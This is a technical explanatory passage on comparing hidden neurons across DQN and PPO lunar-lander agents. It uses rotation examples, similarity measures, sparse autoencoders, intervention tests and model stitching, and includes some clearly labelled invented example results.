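Suppose agent A has two neurons. A1 is +1 when a leg is down and −1 otherwise, and A2 is +1 when the craft is high up and −1 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common in this example, although a real craft would rarely be high up with a leg on the ground. Agent B has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees:

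B1 = (A1 + A2)/√2

B2 = (A2 − A1)/√2

| State | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg down, high up | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Leg down, low | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Legs up, high up | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Legs up, low | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The similarity matrix is the same for both agents. In A, the first two states have a dot product of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and in B it is 1.41 × 0 + 0 × (−1.41) = 0. The first and last states have a dot product of −2 in both agents. RSA with dot products, CKA, Procrustes and linear prediction therefore all give a perfect match.

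The neurons don't match nearly as well. Every correlation between a neuron in A and one in B has an absolute value of 0.71, so the best one-to-one score is 0.71.

The two agents have no labels in common. A's neurons are "leg down" and "high up". B1 is positive only in the first state, so its label is "leg down AND high up". B2 is positive only in the third state, so its label is "high up AND NOT leg down". All four labels have a Jaccard score of 1. Judged by their labels, the agents have perfect explanations but no shared concepts, even though their similarity matrices are identical.

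These are the values before the non-linear function. If both agents apply ReLU, A still has a different pair of activations for each state: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). But in B both low states become (0, 0), so the agent can't distinguish a craft on the ground from one just above it. A rotated layer would need extra neurons to make up for this loss. Khosla and Williams suggest that functions like ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, may be why networks tend to learn some sets of neurons rather than rotated versions of them.

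### What matching has found in other networks

If networks favour particular neurons, rotating a layer should make it match other networks less well. In the example above, one-to-one correlation falls from 1 without rotation to 0.92 at 22.5 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. Khosla and Williams tested this on image classifiers by gradually rotating one network's layer towards a random mixture. Soft matching scores fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened with two random seeds, two network designs (ResNet20 and VGG16) and two sets of training images. Single neurons therefore match better than chance, but this result doesn't show how many have close counterparts.

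*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching individual neurons across eight vision models trained to classify images, match images with text, fill in hidden parts of images or generate new ones. The researchers ran the models on 1,600 generated images, correlated neurons from all layers and kept only pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five best matches. After they grouped neurons that responded to the same thing, around 50 shared concepts typically remained, such as a person's head, an outline or the colour red. Each model has thousands of neurons, so this is evidence that the models share some neurons, not that whole layers match.

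Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of matches changes with model size. They compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, and counted mutual nearest neighbours. The number of matches grew roughly as

matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore gives 41% to 62% more matches, so the share of matched neurons falls. Matched neurons also responded more selectively as models grew, while the others didn't.

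In one test, a matched neuron identified JavaScript in a mixed collection of code with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. This compares just two neurons, but it fits the explanation Dravid and colleagues propose. A neuron dominated by one feature is likely to recur in another network, while a neuron that mixes many features probably mixes them differently in each network.

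The number of mutual nearest neighbours needs a baseline because even unrelated networks have some: the highest correlation in any table belongs to such a pair. If the 4,096 correlations between two layers of 64 neurons were independent random numbers, about 32 pairs would be mutual nearest neighbours, or half of each layer. Real correlations aren't independent, and Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks. The result could differ for small lander networks, so a researcher should repeat the count with untrained agents and also require a minimum correlation.

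Nandan and colleagues used a stricter baseline in their study of five copies of GPT-2 Small. They counted a neuron as universal only if it matched another copy much better than it matched a randomly mixed version of that copy. The share of universal neurons rose only slightly, from 4.7% at 100,000 training steps to 5.7% at 300,000, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. A GPT-2 checkpoint saved well before the end of training would therefore have given almost the same answer. Because all five copies had the same training objective, these results are a baseline for networks that differ only in random seed and can't show what happens when the objective changes.

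Vision models with different objectives are the closest precedent for DQN and PPO. Researchers can train them on the same images to classify, to fill in gaps or to recognise two versions of one picture, much as DQN and PPO can learn the same landing task. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 models that had all learned from the ImageNet-1k collection. They sorted the models into families by design and by whether training had used human labels, then measured how clearly each similarity measure separated the families:

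d′ = (mean within families − mean between families) / √( (variance within + variance between) / 2 )

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |

Of the three measures that fit one layer to another, those with more freedom separated the families less clearly. Models from different families could therefore predict each other's activations relatively well, even though their neurons and geometry differed. RSA, CKA and soft matching also separated models trained with human labels from models of the same design trained without them, especially among convolutional networks.

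If reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, linear prediction should show less difference between DQN and PPO than neuron matching does. The analogy is imperfect because the vision models learned from a fixed set of images, while each agent's actions determine which states it learns from. A high d′ shows that families differ consistently, but the difference could be tiny if models within a family are nearly identical.

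### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative

Single neurons may be the wrong units to match if each one mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces them with features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations. It is a small extra network that the researcher trains on a finished agent. The SAE turns the activations h in one state into a longer list of features z, then reconstructs h from them:

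z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps most features at zero in any given state:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the features)

A common alternative to the penalty, called TopK, keeps only the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

In the rotation example, an SAE with four features could use one feature for each state. If all directions have length 1, the active feature has a value of 1.41. Features for "leg down", "legs up", "high up" and "low" would also reconstruct the layer, but two would be active at a time, and their values would sum to 2. The penalty is therefore lower with one feature per state. This solution works equally well for A and B, because rotating the directions along with the layer leaves the feature values unchanged. The two agents can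 thus have identical SAE features even though their neurons differ. Neither set contains a plain "leg down" feature, so sparse features aren't necessarily the concepts a person would choose.

In a student research project, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained an SAE on a DQN agent that plays Ms. Pacman. The agent's last hidden layer had 512 neurons, and the SAE had 2,048 features, of which 50 could be active at a time. About 80% of the features were never active in 1,000 games, which leaves roughly 400, fewer than the 512 neurons.

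One of the working features was active when the player moved left along the bottom of the screen, and it favoured continuing or turning up. Another was active when the player was losing its last life. DuPlessie considers this feature useless for the agent, because no action can affect the game at that point. But a Q-network still has to estimate that no more points will come, so the feature may have helped it predict returns. A PPO actor wouldn't need it for that purpose, so it would be a good feature to look for in both kinds of agent.

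Policy-gradient agents have interpretable features too. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent learned first from examples and then with A2C. For each concept, such as "the agent chooses bucket 2", they selected every feature that was correct at least 80% of the time. Every time the agent chose a bucket, at least one of that bucket's selected features was active. For shapes, this was true 79% of the time. But when any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features gave false alarms on different decisions.

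One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. That move worked about half the time, as expected if the agent was testing a rule. However, Tan and colleagues also trained their SAE to predict the agent's action scores, so its features unsurprisingly describe actions.

Researchers have also used SAEs on chess networks. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), earlier work recovered features for piece positions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used SAEs to find concepts without a predefined list of labels. All these studies examined different games and networks, so they can't show whether different training methods lead to different features.

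Another problem with comparing agents by their SAE features is that two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input weights and the output directions. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features had good explanations, so a clear explanation doesn't mean that a second SAE would learn the same feature.

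Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) adds a geometric explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, about 75% of the features in one SAE reappeared in another. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, still covered much the same directions as a group in every SAE, as in the rotation example. Removing them affected the model's predictions far less than removing stable features did.

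A study of lander agents would therefore need two SAEs for each agent. If two SAEs on one DQN agent share 60% of their features, 55% between DQN and PPO would be close to the most one could expect. The researcher would also have to match features between agents by their activations in the same states, because comparing directions works for two SAEs on one network but not for two agents, whose directions refer to different sets of neurons.

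### Matching DQN with PPO

No published study seems to match single neurons between DQN and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues compared the algorithms at the same layer, the last one before the outputs, but they measured which on-screen objects affected that layer. The closest result may be in *An Atari Model Zoo*, where Such and colleagues inspected videos of neurons' activations by eye. They found a neuron that detected submarines in a value-based Ape-X agent, but no such specialised neuron in agents trained with two evolutionary methods. Neither of those is a policy-gradient method like PPO.

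With the 20 agents and shared pool of states described earlier, the missing study would be fairly simple.

1. The researcher records the chosen hidden layer of every agent and removes neurons that are never on.
2. For each pair of agents, she calculates all the correlations in half of the flights and finds the best soft matching.
3. She scores this matching in the other half, because a search over so many possible pairings will find some good ones by chance.
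4. She repeats both steps with one layer randomly rotated, and again with untrained networks.
5. She compares the scores between cells with the seed baseline, using the permutation test that shuffles whole agents.
6. She also calculates linear prediction for each pair, in both directions.

The results might look like this invented example.

| Agents | Soft matching | Soft matching after rotation | Linear prediction |
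|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds from the same cell | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| DQN and PPO actor, both discrete | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

Linear prediction works almost as well between DQN and PPO as between two seeds of the same algorithm, so the layers contain nearly the same information. The soft matching score is 0.25 above the rotated baseline for two seeds but only 0.10 above it for DQN and PPO. By this measure, the two algorithms have about 40% as much neuron-level similarity as two seeds.

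The rotated baseline is especially important for agents with continuous actions. Suppose the last hidden layers of two continuous PPO actors varied in only two dimensions, like those of some robot controllers that Andriopoulos and colleagues studied. If each layer had 64 neurons pointing in random directions, almost every neuron would have a partner in the other agent with a correlation above 0.99. Randomly rotated layers would match just as well, so these correlations would not be evidence that single neurons correspond.

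Matching would also test the prediction that DQN's action neurons mainly match neurons in PPO's actor, while DQN's value neurons mainly match neurons in the critic. For each DQN neuron, the researcher can split the output weights into a value part and an action part, then look up the neuron's best correlation with any neuron in the actor and with any neuron in the critic.

She can then compare the labels of the paired neurons. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 but different labels, the labelling procedure may have caused the difference by shifting a threshold or discarding the better formula during its search. If the correlation is only 0.30 but the labels match, there is probably a real difference between the agents that the label doesn't capture.

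## Testing whether matched neurons do the same work

After finding pairs of neurons with matching activations, researchers still have to test whether the neurons in each pair affect their agents' behaviour in the same way. Jiang and colleagues attempted such a test, but they changed the craft's state instead of the neuron.

### Moving the lander

The test starts with the DQN lander to the right of the pad (x = 0.27), drifting left and down with both legs off the ground. Neuron 5 has an activation of 4.00, and the agent fires its left engine. Jiang and colleagues then change x to −0.24 and keep the other inputs fixed. The activation falls to −4.48, and the agent fires its main engine. They conclude that this validates their interpretation of the neuron.

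The experiment tests neuron 5's label. In the first version of the paper, that label is a five-term formula that is true for this craft at x = 0.27 and false at x = −0.24, and the neuron responded as the formula predicts. But the later version's label, "x above 0.23", leads to the same two predictions. Placing the craft at x = 0.10 would distinguish the two labels, because only the first is true there.

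The experiment can't show that neuron 5 caused the change of engine. Every neuron in the first hidden layer receives the new position, and every later neuron depends on that layer, so many activations probably changed at once. Any of them could have changed the action.

In Blackjack, we can estimate how much one neuron contributed to a change of action. Jiang and colleagues changed a hand of 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9, which turned neuron 28 off and changed the action from stick to hit. The neuron's activation fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and its output weights for the two actions differ by 0.214. Its effect on the gap between the two actions' estimates was therefore at most 3.07 × 0.214, or about 0.66.

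That is too little to make a good agent hit on 20. Without a usable ace, 12 of the 13 possible cards lose at once, so hitting is worth at most −11/13, or about −0.85. Sticking is worth more than 0, because the dealer can win only with exactly 21, so the true gap between the two actions is more than 11/13. If the agent's estimates are roughly correct, turning off neuron 28 alone would not make it hit, so other neurons must have contributed to the change.

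### Changing one neuron and keeping the state

A stronger test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the neuron's activation by hand and leaves the state as it is.

1. She feeds a state into the network and records the outputs.
2. She feeds in the same state again, replaces the neuron's activation with another value, and lets the later layers compute their outputs from it.
3. She records how the outputs and the action change.
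4. She repeats this for every state in the shared pool.
5. She lets the agent fly complete attempts with the replacement in place at every step, and compares its return with that of the unchanged agent from the same starting conditions.

For neuron 5, two interventions would complete the published experiment.

| Position of the craft | Activation of neuron 5 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 4.00 | Left engine |
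| −0.24 | −4.48 | Main engine |
| 0.27 | −4.48, set by hand | Unknown |
| −0.24 | 4.00, set by hand | Unknown |

If the agent switched to the main engine in the third row, turning off neuron 5 would be enough to change the action. If it still fired the left engine in the third row but fired the main engine in the fourth, the other neurons would account for the change.

The replacement activation can be zero, the neuron's mean over the pool, or its value in another state. Using the mean removes what the neuron encodes about the current state but keeps its usual contribution to the next layer, while using zero removes both.

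This difference could explain a puzzling result from Norton, who studied a PPO agent that played Pong with only three active neurons in a layer shared by the actor and critic. One of these neurons had almost the same average activation whichever action the agent took, but its activation had a correlation of 0.52 with the value estimate. Removing the neuron cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton explains this result by calling the neuron a value encoder.

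But a trained PPO agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions, so the neuron must have affected the score through the action outputs. It may matter only in combination with the other two neurons. Or it may add a nearly constant amount to some of the logits, which setting it to zero would remove. Setting it to its mean instead would keep that amount, so a much smaller drop in score would support the second explanation.

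The mean isn't always the better choice. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared replacement with the mean and with zero in models that score language models' answers. Results varied more with the mean, so the study used zero. A lander study should report results for both.

### Comparing with other neurons

Changing any neuron may disturb the agent a little, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of changing a typical neuron. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison by setting neurons that track value to zero and, separately, an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. Zeroing the value neurons shifted the peaks and troughs of a later neuron's activation, while zeroing the random ones hardly affected it.

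For the lander, the random neurons should also be on in about the same share of states as the neuron under test, and their activations should vary by a similar amount. Otherwise the control might include neurons that never fire, and removing those has no effect.

Another control is to check for effects that should be absent. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this with a network that solves Sudoku. In 1,000 puzzle states where two cells each had only one possible digit, the researchers set the neurons for one of these cells to their means. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59 and its score (logit) fell by 11.4, while the score for the digit in the other cell rose by only 0.66. Similarly, a lander neuron that supposedly controls the side engines should have little effect in states where the craft only needs to brake.

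### Backup neurons

A neuron can matter even if removing it doesn't change the agent's action, because other neurons may do the same job. Suppose the main engine's Q-value is 4 points above the next highest, and two neurons each add 3 points to it. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1 point, so the agent still fires the main engine, but removing both puts that engine 2 points behind and changes the action.

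Other parts of a network can even make up for a disabled layer. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes an agent that could still solve mazes with its last convolutional layer disabled, although it needed more steps on average.

Redundant neurons can make two similar agents look different. If DQN has one neuron for braking and PPO has two copies of it, removing one braking neuron affects DQN but may not affect PPO. The researcher should therefore also remove groups of neurons with highly correlated activations. She should also record changes in Q-values or logits, which can reveal effects too small to change the action.

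### Activations that never occur together

An intervention can also create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. The later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to normal flight. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such combinations are common across a wide range of intervention methods.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of activations is:

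D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here a is the list of activations after the change, μ is the list of their normal averages, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In a state where both are at 1, D is 1.0. Setting one of them to −1 raises D to 6.3, although −1 is an ordinary value for that neuron alone. Setting it to its mean of 0 instead gives a D of 3.2, so even replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can produce an unnatural combination of activations.

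The library flags any D above 2 by default. This would be far too strict for a whole layer of 64 neurons, because the average of D² over normal states equals the number of neurons, 64, so a typical D is about 8. A better cutoff is the distance that only 1% of the states in the pool exceed.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that estimates from interventions include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. The researcher can reduce these effects by taking the replacement from a state that is similar in most other respects, or by moving the neuron's activation only part of the way to the replacement value.

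### A common scale for engines and throttles

A DQN agent picks one of four actions and a continuous PPO agent sends two throttle values, so the researcher has to convert both outputs into the same units. The simplest choice is engine power as a fraction of the maximum. M is the average power of the main engine, and S is the average power of the right engine minus that of the left.

For an agent with four actions, both follow from the action probabilities:

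M = P(main)

S = P(right) − P(left)

DQN's greedy policy picks one action with probability 1, so in a single state M can only be 0 or 1, and S can only be −1, 0 or 1. Averaging over many states can give values in between.

For continuous actions, the Farama Foundation's documentation gives the thresholds, but its wording leaves open whether the left engine reaches full power at −1 or at −0.5. The simulator code in *lunar_lander.py*, from an older version of the library, settles this in favour of −1. With a main throttle u and a side throttle v, the rules are:

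main power = (1 + u)/2 if u > 0, otherwise 0

side power = v if |v| > 0.5, otherwise 0

PPO samples u and v from normal distributions, so the researcher has to convert the samples to power before averaging them. If u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the samples fire the engine and M is about 0.35, whereas converting the mean of u would give zero power.

In this invented example, a neuron in a DQN agent is matched with one in a continuous PPO agent, and both are on when the craft is right of the pad. A researcher takes 100 states in which both neurons are on and sets each neuron to its mean activation. The DQN agent's choices change as follows.

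| DQN's action | States before | States after |
|---|---|---|
| Left engine | 60 | 30 |
| Main engine | 25 | 30 |
| Right engine | 5 | 10 |
| Nothing | 10 | 30 |

M rises from 0.25 to 0.30. S goes from 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 to 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20.

For simplicity, suppose PPO's outputs are the same in all 100 states. Before the change, the mean throttles are −0.2 for the main engine and −0.6 for the side engines. After it, they are −0.1 and −0.3. Both standard deviations are 0.3 before and after. Averaging over the bell curves gives these results.

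| | DQN before | DQN after | DQN change | PPO before | PPO after | PPO change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main power, M | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 | +0.07 |
| Side power, S | −0.55 | −0.20 | +0.35 | −0.48 | −0.17 | +0.31 |

In both agents, the neuron mainly increases use of the left engine, by a similar amount. If random neurons of equal activity change S by only about 0.05, this would be good evidence that the two neurons do the same work in these states.

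The PPO result depends on random sampling. If the agent always used its mean throttles, the side throttle would go from −0.6 to −0.3, and −0.3 is too weak to fire the engine. S would then change by 0.60 instead of 0.31, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether PPO samples its actions or uses the means.

M and S should also stay separate. According to the code, a full burn of the main engine gives the craft an average push of about 1.73 units, and a side engine gives 0.24. PPO's change of 0.07 in M therefore changes the push more than its change of 0.31 in S. But the side engines also turn the craft, because they push above its centre, and this effect would be lost in a single total.

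Some differences come directly from the action space. An agent with four actions can't fire two engines at once, so a neuron that makes it use the main engine more often may reduce its use of the side engines. A continuous agent can increase its use of both together, as can the DQN agent with a grid of 20 throttle combinations.

Averages can also hide differences between states. Two neurons could both raise S by 0.3 on average, one when the craft is high up and the other just before landing. The researcher should list each neuron's effect in every state of the pool and correlate the two partners' lists. Doing the same for neurons that aren't partners provides the baseline.

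A DQN neuron whose output weights consist mostly of a value part should have little effect on M or S, however well it matches a neuron in PPO's critic. For such pairs, the researcher can instead compare the change in DQN's average Q-value with the change in the critic's estimate.

### Joining parts of two agents

Stitching tests a whole layer at once. The researcher cuts two networks in the middle, keeps the first part of one (the encoder) and the last part of the other (the controller), and connects them with a simple map:

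stitched agent(s) = controller_B( T · encoder_A(s) + b )

The table of weights T and the offsets b translate A's activations into the form that B's controller normally receives. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that least squares can find a linear map directly, by making the translated activations as close as possible to B's own in the same states. If the stitched agent performs about as well as B, the two layers are compatible.

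Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used stitching to reuse parts of agents and avoid training new ones. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on CarRacing, a driving game viewed from above. The agents had five discrete actions: steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake and do nothing. The grass colour, camera zoom and task varied between agents.

R3L picks a set of anchor states and describes every other state by its cosine similarity to each anchor, instead of fitting a map. Two encoders with different activations can produce nearly the same list of similarities if they arrange the states in the same way. The controllers must learn to use these lists as input, so R3L requires training new agents.

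A later method, SAPS, works with ordinary agents. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected pairs of anchor images that show the same situation with different backgrounds, either by recolouring the images or by replaying the same actions in both versions of the game. They calculated a map with weights and offsets, as in the formula above, from the two encoders' activations for these pairs. They then tested the stitched agents without further training.

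| Encoder and controller | No map | R3L | SAPS | Agent without stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, different seeds | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| CarRacing, controller with reordered actions | 106 | 781 | 846 | 879 |
| CarRacing, controller without the "do nothing" action | 213 | 824 | 781 | 889 |
| CarRacing, controller for slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
| LunarLander, different seeds | −413 | – | 19 | 221 |

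The CarRacing rows use encoders from agents trained on green grass, and the LunarLander row uses agents trained with a white background. The last column gives ordinary agents without R3L. R3L's unstitched agents scored only 624 on slow driving, so stitching doesn't fully explain its low score on that task.

SAPS nearly matched normal agents in most CarRacing tests but failed in LunarLander. With normal gravity, it averaged between 8 and 52 across the four combinations of background colours, far below the 200 needed to solve the task. With a controller trained in weaker gravity, its averages fell to −242 and −204. Ricciardi and colleagues couldn't train R3L agents on LunarLander at all.

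They suggest that LunarLander is sensitive to small errors in the map, because a slight deviation can cause a crash. They also attribute the low averages mainly to a few very poor agents. But the standard deviations were only 44 to 61 points, which suggests that few of the stitched agents came close to 200. In both games, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 to the receiver's own. A close match between layers therefore doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other.

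Neither R3L nor SAPS has been used to join a value-based agent to a policy-gradient one, or an agent with discrete actions to one with continuous actions. All the R3L agents used PPO. SAPS reports exactly the same CarRacing scores as R3L for stitching without a map, so it probably used the same agents. The closest either came to changing the action space was reordering CarRacing's actions or removing one.

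Both also cut the network straight after the image-processing layers, which leaves most of the decision-making to the controller. The good CarRacing scores therefore mainly show that the agents had similar visual features. A lander that receives eight numbers as input has no image-processing layers, so stitching its networks would mean joining layers involved in choosing the action.

### What a stitch between DQN and PPO would show

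Connecting a DQN encoder to a PPO controller would test whether a simple map can translate DQN's layer into the information the controller needs to land. The controller would still output throttle values, even though DQN was trained with four actions.

The result depends on where the researcher cuts the networks. Each neuron in PPO's first hidden layer starts with a weighted sum of the eight inputs, and a linear map from the raw state can reproduce these sums exactly, so a successful stitch there would not be evidence about DQN. If the cut comes after the last hidden layer, the controller is just a weighted sum for each throttle, so the test only shows whether a weighted sum of DQN's neurons can predict the two throttle means. With three hidden layers, cutting after the second avoids both problems.

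Even there, a successful stitch can be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected a network that had learned only to recognise patches of colour to one that recognised handwritten digits. They trained the map between the networks on the colour patches, which contained no digits. The stitched network classified 100% of the patches correctly, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Stitching also worked when they replaced the encoder with ten clusters of random noise. The map only had to send each colour or cluster to a region that the digit network classified as one of the ten digits.

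Another reason for caution is that Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, could connect a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the map between the layers produces different activations that happen to give similar results.

Both problems can arise when the map is trained on the stitched network's task performance. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting the map to the receiver's activations instead. A lander study should do the same and never train the map on landing rewards. It also needs the following controls.

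| Encoder or map | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|
| PPO encoder from another seed | The procedure works for agents of the same kind |
| Untrained DQN encoder | DQN's training isn't needed |
| Raw state instead of an encoder | The map and the controller can do the work alone |
| Map that connects each PPO neuron to only one DQN neuron | The layers correspond neuron by neuron |

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests using a randomly initialised encoder to measure how much the stitch itself learns. This control is needed because even random layers can preserve much of their input.

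The map should also be simple. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses connecting layers of very low capacity so that they align the activations without improving the network. Even a linear map is large for small lander networks. Connecting two layers of 64 neurons takes 64 × 64 weights and 64 offsets, or 4,160 parameters, almost as many as the 4,996 in a complete network with two such hidden layers and four outputs.

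A linear map also mixes neurons freely, so an ordinary stitch tests the layer as a whole. The two agents that differed only by a 45-degree rotation would pass perfectly, even though their neurons had no labels in common. The one-to-one map is stricter because it has only 64 weights and 64 offsets once the pairs are fixed, and it can't undo a rotation. If DQN and PPO stitched well with the linear map but badly with the one-to-one map, their layers would share information, but their individual neurons wouldn't correspond.

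Return alone is a coarse measure of success, because a stitched agent may land safely while flying quite differently from the original. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes a similar point about classifiers and compares the full output probabilities for each example. For landers, the researcher can compare M and S in every state of the pool.

She should also connect a PPO encoder to a DQN controller. This stitched agent might choose good actions but estimate returns badly, since an actor doesn't have to represent value. Comparing its Q-values with those of the original DQN agent would reveal such errors even if the stitched agent landed well.

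To test a single pair, the researcher can replace one PPO neuron's activation with the rescaled activation of its DQN partner and leave the other 63 neurons unchanged. If the PPO agent flies as before, but flies worse when the replacement comes from a random DQN neuron, the partner encodes the information the PPO agent uses from that neuron. This doesn't show how the DQN agent uses the partner neuron, so she also has to change that neuron inside the DQN agent and compare its effects on M and S.
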